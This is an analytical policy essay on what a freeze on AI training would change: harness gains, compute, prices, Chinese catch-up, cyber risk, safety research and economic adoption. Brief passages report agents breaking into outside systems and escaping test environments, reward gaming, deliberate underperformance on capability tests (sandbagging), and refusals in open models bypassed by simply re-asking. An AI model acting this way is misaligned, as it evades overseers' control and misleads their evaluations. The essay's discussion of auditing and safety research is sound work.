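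Stronger models seem to depend less on their harness for familiar work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected results from software agents in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Hu and colleagues also found that the harness mattered less for stronger models on bug fixing, but it mattered more for them on larger, more open-ended tasks, where only the newest models consistently benefited from a complex harness. Anthropic's Claude Code raised Qwen3.7-Max's score on ProgramBench by 9.5 points. A more elaborate harness can also make results worse. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 cost more and scored lower in harnesses made for them than in the bare one.

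On this evidence, longer reasoning, repeated attempts and better harnesses could improve today's models by the equivalent of half a year of ordinary progress on average, at a generous estimate. The gains could be far larger on some tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, released on the same day but obtained with different harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

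| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Memory evidently mattered more than the amount of reasoning. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with memory and no reasoning beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. The Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses.

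In July, while testing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found a problem with the official harness for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

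Much of Astra's 37-point jump therefore came from removing a handicap. OpenAI already uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so its customers would gain little from them in a freeze. ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The weights probably mattered too, since similar changes raised Sol only to 38%, though on a different set of games. However, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's harness raised Claude Opus 5 from its official 30.16% to 99.95%. If that result holds on the same games, a model older than Astra already had the ability and lacked only the right software. The claim comes from the harness's maker, so it needs an independent check.

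These results don't establish a rate at which fixed models improve. A developer can switch memory on only once, and a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for further gains. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most work.

### GPT-6 Astra on open problems in mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made up of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose online catalogue listed 652 unsolved Erdős problems in August 2026, chose 68 that he considered especially important and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of inference and 72 hours of working time, and has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that software can check. A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

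Epoch AI then gave the same version of Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent setups. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

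Epoch AI puts the cost of the original run at roughly $20,000, so getting two and a half times as many solutions took about 11 times as much money. A pricing mistake complicates this comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's actual prices were about twice those the harness assumed, so its failed attempts in the original run cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also solved problem 1 in that run, but the solution didn't count because its $405 cost was over the limit. In effect, a run costing about $37,000 solved three problems, and the remaining $180,000 or so of spending added two.

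Adamczewski and Bloom also report that all 172 attempts at 56 other problems failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be below 2% with 95% confidence. The chances surely differ from problem to problem, as they did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. Extra attempts help mainly on problems the model solves occasionally.

This is also a poor basis for a general rate, because Epoch AI changed the budget, the setup and the number of attempts at the same time and left a systematic test to future work. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. One 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code. Some attempts may therefore have started from a correct idea but run out of money before the Lean proof was finished.

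By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a release of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI produced with an unreleased model, so they don't show what Astra could have done with more compute. An earlier case is more relevant to a freeze. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said the public version of Claude Fable had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that his claim still needs a like-for-like public comparison. If he is right, a released model could do new mathematics that nobody had asked it to do, and people would go on making such discoveries after training stopped.

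### Where the gains run out

Running an existing model more times on the same problems brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* ran GPT-5 32 times on a set of hard mathematics problems. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer new solutions, and the total seemed to level off below 50%. Together, all the models Epoch AI had tested had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and it estimated that repeated runs of all of them would stay below 70%. GPT-6 Astra later scored about 98% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest problems. Faulty problems may explain part of the earlier ceiling, but the new model's weights probably also let it solve problems that the older models would not have solved with more runs.

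Selecting the best of several attempts also requires a way to check answers. A proof can be checked, but nobody can test a business strategy a hundred times and keep the version that worked. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, made this point about OpenAI's August results, according to eWeek. Epoch AI likewise found that reasoning barely improved creative writing, although about 90% of the tests it compared showed some improvement. Choosing the most common answer doesn't remove the need for a check, because a model that misunderstands a question may give the same wrong answer most of the time.

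Long jobs are difficult because errors accumulate. If a job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. Better scaffolding could help a good deal. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) found that tuning a harness mainly made results more reliable and did little to improve the best ones. AI could therefore become considerably more useful to businesses during a freeze without becoming noticeably more capable at its best.

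The information in fixed weights also goes out of date. As of late October 2026, the latest published training-data cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested on the Erdős problems was June 2026. Three years into a ban on all training, those models would have no later information except what they could find with tools. Search works well for single facts, such as a new law or the latest version of a program. It works less well for a new field of research, because the model has to reread the material for each task, and Hu and colleagues found that condensing it can lose important details. Fine-tuning could update the weights cheaply, so a regulator might want to exempt small updates, but companies could use the same exemption to add skills.

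### Moving training chips to customers

Most AI chips can be used both to train models and to run them for customers. Stratechery gives the example of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI used for training. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over its full capacity of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips to serve Claude's customers, and expected to have it within the month.

If a laboratory spends a share r of its compute on research and training, moving that share to serving customers multiplies its serving capacity by 1/(1 − r). Epoch AI has estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $2 billion on inference. Moving all the research and training compute to inference would have multiplied OpenAI's serving capacity by 3.5. The research share has probably fallen since then because revenue has grown so fast. With an even split, the same move would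 double capacity.

A ban on final training runs alone would free much less compute for serving existing models than a ban that also stopped experiments. Final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so shifting that compute to serving would have raised serving capacity by only a quarter. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve all compute for outside customers would free the rest of the research compute, because it would stop experiments too.

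Customers could use the extra capacity for longer reasoning and more attempts, but a 3.5-fold increase allows only three or four attempts instead of one. They would probably notice lower prices and looser usage limits more than better answers. If demand for compute grew 2.6-fold a year, it would use up even a 3.5-fold increase in about 16 months.

### Cheaper AI at the same level

Falling prices seem to be the part of AI progress that depends least on better frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from MIT FutureTech, found a factor of only five to ten a year.

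Epoch AI compared prices per token, but reasoning models use many more tokens for each answer, so an answer can be expensive even when tokens are cheap. MIT FutureTech compared the total cost of running a test, which is closer to what a customer pays. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it found that better algorithms gave a gain of about threefold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

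Both estimates track the cheapest model that reaches a certain score, which is usually a newly trained one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year, much faster than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress. The figure depends on subjective weights, and it probably overstates the gain from better methods alone, because developers can also distill later models from stronger ones. But models that need less training compute are usually smaller and cheaper to run, so falling compute requirements probably account for much of the fall in prices.

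A ban on all training would end the price declines that come from new models. Even if new models accounted for all of the threefold yearly gain estimated by MIT FutureTech, competition and better hardware would still cut prices by 1.7 to 3.3 times a year. A task that costs $100 today would then cost between $9 and $36 after two years, compared with $1 to $4 on the old trend. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because some of the threefold gain comes from better software for running existing models. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% without changing the model. But competition can't keep lowering prices once profit margins are gone.

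A freeze that banned only more capable models would still let developers train small models that match today's best. Prices could then keep falling for years, and laboratories barred from building better models would have a strong incentive to build cheaper ones.

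## Who catches up during a freeze, and which risks remain

A rule against training anything better than the current best model would still let other developers catch up to it. If such a rule had taken effect when GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points, a developer at 155 could have gained 11 points without breaking it. More developers would therefore reach the frontier. A ban on all training would stop followers from catching up this way, provided it covered them. If it covered only US companies, developers elsewhere could catch up and then overtake them.

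How fast trailing developers would catch up during a freeze depends on how they keep up now. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. Companies with so much less compute stay close to the frontier partly by using what the leaders have already worked out.

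### How followers keep up

| Channel | What a follower gets | What happens once the leaders stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | A finished model to run or train further | Continues, because trailing developers publish most of the best open weights |
| Distillation | Training data from a stronger model | Works until the follower nears the frozen level |
| Published or leaked methods | A way past other people's failed experiments | The backlog runs out in months unless the leaders keep experimenting |
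| Staff movement | Know-how that nobody has written down | May increase if only one country stops |
| Theft | Weights or code | Stays possible, but there is nothing newer to steal |

Distillation probably does the most to help followers catch up, and it takes little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs scored 94.3% on a maths test, close to R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions it scored 62.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers targeted, and a follower still has to do its own RL to get strong reasoning.

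Distillation could continue during a freeze as long as the leaders kept selling access. If a government made them use all their compute for outside customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests for the first stage, followers would have more frontier output to learn from than they do now. But each follower would gain less from it as its own model approached the teacher model's level. The leaders could also limit who can buy access to their best models, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

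Methods spread more slowly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Even a developer that knew exactly what to do would need about three months for the training run. During a freeze, followers would work through what the leaders had already found, and would learn more only if the leaders kept experimenting and the results got out. Rules that force companies to publish could therefore help followers abroad. AI Futures Project would like all AI research to be public under an international agreement, but is less in favor of the United States doing this alone.

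Researchers move between the United States and China in both directions, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Pay is probably one reason, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. A stop in the United States alone could change this, because anyone who still wanted to train frontier models would have to do it elsewhere. Opponents of a pause expect the least cautious researchers to leave first.

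Theft could end a lead overnight, and AI Futures Project considers US companies far from able to protect their models against a determined state. It thinks a slowdown could even leave the United States with a larger lead later, when models are much more powerful, but only if companies used the time to improve their security.

Open release is a business decision, and companies change their minds about it. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek published R1. A freeze would probably make leading companies less willing to release their models openly, because a company that can't build a better model loses more by giving its best one away. A follower that earns little from its model has less to lose by releasing it.

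### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up slightly from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the ECI many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of these versions.

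This standard is lenient because it counts the open model as caught up once a match can't be statistically ruled out. If the open model had to score higher than the closed one, the lag would be six months. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. These stricter figures are more useful for a freeze, because a follower has caught up only when its model is as good as the leader's.

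Open models may be more than six months behind the frontier. They do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though part of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own paper claimed three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

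The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a separate estimate for hacking in July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to work that requires an expert with a decade of experience. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models of four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

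AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from only a few simulations. But a real attack is more like the network than like the short tasks, so an error in the seven-month figure would matter more. AISI also did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 comes from different tests, but it gives no sign that the gap closed over the summer.

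### Whether China would need a year

AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after a US halt. The group expects it to take longer because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Since the lag has stayed roughly constant, the estimate implies that Chinese progress would slow to between a third and two-thirds of its present pace.

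Others expect the lead to disappear faster. President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks China would rapidly catch up, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Recent events seem at first to support him. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Amodei estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks.

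In tests of hacking, however, K3 trailed the strongest US models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. The tests were preliminary, but they give no reason to think Amodei was wrong in May.

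The choice of benchmark explains much of the disagreement. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) notes that none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported covered cybersecurity or serious mathematics. Moonshot's K3 was less than two months behind the US frontier on one popular index that favours coding and agent work, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI.

scaling01, a pseudonymous blogger, also makes a distinction that matters a great deal for a freeze. The usual figure looks backward and asks how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. After a freeze, the question is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If both progress steadily at the same pace, the answers are the same, but after a sudden jump at the frontier the second can be much longer. By scaling01's projection, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview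 about 11 months after its release, or about nine months on the steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai. The blogger had to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own scale and fitted the trends to few models, so the dates could easily be off by several months.

Those projections assume that Chinese developers can keep learning from new American models. If a US halt prevented that, a year would not be a long estimate of the time they would need to catch up if the halt began right after a big advance, but it would be too long if the halt began just before one. AI Futures Project may also underestimate how long Chinese developers could keep learning from US companies, because the existing models would still be on sale and Chinese developers could distill them until they caught up.

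There are signs that the US lead has been growing. CFR suggests that American companies may be pulling ahead by using AI in their research, and Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, has said that the gap may be widening. But a US halt would give up the advantage that CFR describes. Matching the frozen level would probably take about a year, give or take several months, as long as nobody steals the weights.

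Going beyond that level would be harder, because Chinese developers would have no stronger model to copy and export controls would still restrict their chips. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute can find new methods faster than those with a lot, since experiments need compute and most notable advances have come from companies that had plenty. During a US halt, China would therefore take longer to move clearly ahead than to draw level, unless its chip supply improved in the meantime.

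### What a freeze leaves in the world

A freeze would not make any existing model less dangerous. GPT-6 Astra and the other models that can do serious hacking would still exist. Their developers can at least watch for misuse, ban users, improve the filters and withdraw a model if necessary.

AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options when a model's weights are open. Anyone can copy the files and run them unmonitored, and people with access to the weights can often undo training that taught the model to refuse. The testers rarely needed to undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, they just asked again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks the two institutes requested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes open models as much further behind on safety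 than on ability.

K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own once someone gives it access and tells it to attack. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a bank. But a low success rate is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. AISI estimates that a run of that length costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is weaker on these attacks.

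More people could become able to run capable models during a freeze. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of new frontier models within a year of their release. If that still holds, a freeze that allowed training below a set limit might let home computers run models nearly as good as today's best in about a year. But today's leading models may be harder to shrink, and the earlier trend relied on a steady supply of new methods and of stronger models to help train the small ones. A ban on all training would prevent new small models from catching up if people obeyed it, although they could still run the open-weight models already released.

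Companies would also keep the agents they already use. Some of this year's agents broke into outside systems during tests, and a freeze would not correct this behaviour. Companies could restrict what agents do and monitor them more closely. But if the fault lies in the weights, the obvious repair is more training, which a ban on all training would forbid unless the law made an exception.

### More time for defenders

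AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. People who defend computer systems can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. At present, closed models improve again before open models catch up, so defenders always face several deadlines at once. A freeze that let followers continue would leave one last deadline, between six months and a year away on the evidence above. If followers had to stop too, that deadline would disappear, and defenders would face only the hacking that existing models already make possible.

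Fixing flaws also carries a risk, because attackers can learn from a published fix before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Such an attack needs only one click from the victim. More time would help software makers only if they used it to deliver updates faster, since just publishing more fixes would give attackers more to study.

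During a freeze, defenders could test against the same weights that attackers would use, which is impossible with a model that doesn't exist yet. The threat could still grow, because better scaffolding can make an old model a more capable attacker. Lawmaking would take longer than patching. The US government took three years to replace its pause on gain-of-function research with permanent rules, so a freeze of a few months could help with patches but would be of little use to legislators who hadn't already drafted something.

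Amodei makes a similar case for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. He thinks that if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models became critically powerful, and they used it well, it could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in TechRadar). The AI Futures Project adds that a slowdown frees compute, which some safety research needs in large amounts to run experiments or monitor models as they work.

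A freeze could hold back safety research, depending on how the rule is written. Reserving all compute for outside customers would shut down much of the safety research inside AI companies, along with their other internal work. The group would like to allow safety work even in a full pause, if capability research could be kept out. Researchers elsewhere could continue by using open weights or paying for access like any other customer.

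### Whether safety research needs new models

Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that it would damage the safety research it was meant to help. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, watch it fail and correct it. A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which, on this view, they could already control fairly well. The opponents also pointed to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when safety researchers had no broadly capable model to study and produced mostly theory that has aged badly. Much of the useful progress came later, from techniques such as training a model on human ratings of its answers. Those techniques also made models more useful, which suggests that safety and capability research are hard to separate.

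The history is a fair warning against stopping too early, but the argument is much weaker now than it was in 2023. Today's models have broken out of test environments, gamed their rewards and entered other people's computers, and their developers can't yet prevent this. A researcher restricted to GPT-4 might have run out of serious problems to study, but the models of late 2026 would provide enough for years.

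Much of this year's safety work has used existing models, including Anthropic's monitor for escape attempts and METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's systems. AISI has a team that studies the internal workings of models, and some of its research depends on open weights. Anthropic's safety project with Claude agents suggests that existing models can also do some of the safety work themselves. But none of these examples shows that a safeguard developed on one model will work on a much stronger one.

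The main disagreement is about whether research on today's models would apply to stronger ones. If stronger models fail in ways that today's models already show in milder form, a year of work on today's models would be useful. But if some dangerous behaviour appears only at higher levels of ability, researchers can't observe it during a freeze, however long it lasts. The 2023 opponents of a freeze expected AI to improve gradually by default, with each generation only modestly stronger than the last. If so, most lessons from one generation should carry over to the next, which weakens their objection to a short freeze. Their objection to a ten-year freeze is stronger, because researchers would eventually have learned most of what they could from the old models.

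AI Futures Project partly agrees with the opponents, since it thinks time is worth more later, when AI systems are better research assistants and the danger is greater. The group is confident that a strong slowdown should begin once AI can fully automate programming, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some members think starting one today would clearly help, while others expect it to do little or no good. All favour trying a moderate slowdown now, so that companies and officials learn how to manage a stricter one.

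The opponents also warned that a pause would shift development to countries with looser standards, and that warning has held up better. If only the United States stopped, in a year or two the best model in the world might be one whose weights anyone can download and whose safeguards anyone can remove. AI Futures Project hopes China would follow a US slowdown because it also wants AI to be safe. China's response to Amodei's appeal was not encouraging. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", but he was answering an essay that had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, not a proposal that both countries stop.

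A freeze could also make it harder to check existing models. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because its developer trained it to or for reasons of its own. AI Futures Project suggests that auditors look for this by fine-tuning the model on those tasks and seeing whether its performance suddenly improves. This takes very little compute, but fine-tuning is a form of training, so auditors would need permission to do it under a ban on all training.

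## The economic effects of models that already exist

Most businesses have barely started to use the AI models that already exist. In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. Economic output could therefore keep rising for years after AI progress stopped, as more firms adopted existing models and learned to use them well. Estimates of this increase differ by more than a factor of ten.

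### Why adoption takes so long

Economists often compare AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with a big electric motor, which saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first commercial power stations opened. Their share passed half only around 1920. David links roughly half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the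 spread of electric motors.

Much of this delay would probably have happened even if nobody had improved the motor after 1900. Owners had working steam-powered factories, and it made sense to rebuild them only when they wore out. But electricity also got much cheaper over those decades, whereas a ban on all training would stop part of the fall in AI prices.

Official statistics can miss the early stages of such a change, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesign its work around a new technology. The firm sells less that year, and the national accounts don't count the redesign as an investment, so its productivity seems to fall. Later the redesign raises output, but the statistics don't count it as an input, so productivity seems to grow faster than it does. The economists estimate that by the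 end of 2017, unmeasured investments of this kind related to computers had left US productivity 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. If AI follows the same pattern, the strongest productivity gains could appear in the statistics several years into a freeze.

Firms that adopt AI have to do similar work. An insurance claims clerk uses several computer systems, and a model can't settle a claim until someone gives it access to all of them while keeping it out of other customers' records. Someone also has to answer for the model's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A manager who distrusts the model and rechecks all its output will save little time.

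Employees need practice too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which managers demand higher output but give staff no time to learn the tools, which undermines the gains they want. Some tasks don't get faster at all. AI can help a home inspector write the report, but the inspector still has to drive to the house.

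### The standard calculation

Economists usually estimate the effect of AI with a simple formula based on Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

For example, if AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 4% of the economy, the same output costs 2% less. Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to labour and capital combined.

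The best-known low estimate is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025; working paper 2024), which puts the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) from AI at 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of US work, weighted by wages, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. He averages two early experiments to get a saving of 27% of labour costs, which is 14.4% of total costs because labour is a little over half of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives the 0.66%. According to MIT Sloan, he expects GDP to rise by about 1%. He thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

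Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses much the same formula but gets a far larger number. The company had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chat service and estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI and that AI saved 80% of the time. Anthropic then weighted each kind of task by its share of US wages and assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the sample. If every US firm adopted these models over ten years and the models never improved, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and TFP by an extra 1.08%.

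Over ten years, this TFP gain is about 16 times Acemoglu's, and the table shows where the difference comes from. The share of work in Anthropic's estimate is inferred from its results. An 80% time saving makes a task five times as fast, and Anthropic uses the natural logarithm of five, 1.61, in its calculation. Dividing the total gain of 18% by 1.61 gives a share of about 11%.

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
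|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | About 11% |
| Labour time or cost saved on that work | 27% | 80% |
| Value used in the formula | 0.27 | 1.61 |
| Labour's share of costs | About 53% | 60% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | About 10.8% |

The larger saving accounts for a factor of 3, the larger share of work for a factor of 2.4, and the logarithm for a factor of 2. The logarithm is appropriate if people do more of a task when it gets cheaper, so that spending on it stays the same. If firms instead need tasks in fixed proportions, speeding up 11% of the work this way frees about 9% of workers' time and raises output per worker by about 10% over the decade, instead of 20%.

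The next table applies Acemoglu's formula, without logarithms, to a wider range of inputs.

| Share of work affected | 27% of labour saved | 50% saved | 80% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 11% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 8.5% |

Acemoglu's share of 4.6% now looks too low. It relies on a figure of 23% from a study of computer vision, a different technology, and models have become far cheaper and more capable since then. His estimate of a 27% saving has held up better. In the controlled experiments that Anthropic lists, AI reduced the time taken by 56%, 40%, 26% or 14%, and in one case increased it.

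Anthropic's estimate of an 80% time saving is probably too high, because it leaves out the time people spent checking and finishing the work after the conversation ended, and because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Claude's time estimates are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks, their rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. On the other hand, the sample predates the models of 2026 and includes only chats, so it misses most of the work that agents now do.

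It seems reasonable to assume that today's models can help with 11% to 20% of work and save 27% to 50% of the labour it takes. Output would then rise by 1.6% to 5.3% over ten years. In a US economy of about $30 trillion, that is worth $500 billion to $1.6 trillion a year by the end of the ten years.

Newer estimates have moved towards this range from both sides. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's two inputs with more recent evidence and a wider range of occupations, and puts the gain at about 1.5% by 2035. Anthropic lowered its estimate in January 2026, in an edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index* based on two million conversations. AI speeds up complex tasks the most but also fails at them more often, and allowing for failures reduced the estimated extra growth in labour productivity to about 1% a year.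 That is about 6% in TFP over a decade, four times the Penn Wharton figure.

All of these calculations leave out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper and argues that even a mild change, such as more use of computing in research and development, could double the growth rate of productivity. Anthropic acknowledges the same gap in its estimate. The omission matters less in a freeze, because most of the discoveries would presumably have come from later models. But existing models have already proved new theorems and would continue to.

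### What happened when programmers adopted AI

Programmers have used AI longer and more heavily than most workers, so they provide the best evidence on how adoption affects output. He et al. studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) each engineer completed per month. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

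Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal after ten months. But part of this rise occurred among all developers, whether or not they used AI. In the researchers' main estimate, AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

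The pull requests got larger, and developers didn't simply work longer hours. Developers using AI produced 44% more in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase is not statistically significant. This resembles the difference between new and old factories in David's account, although the newer code also uses more modern languages and tools.

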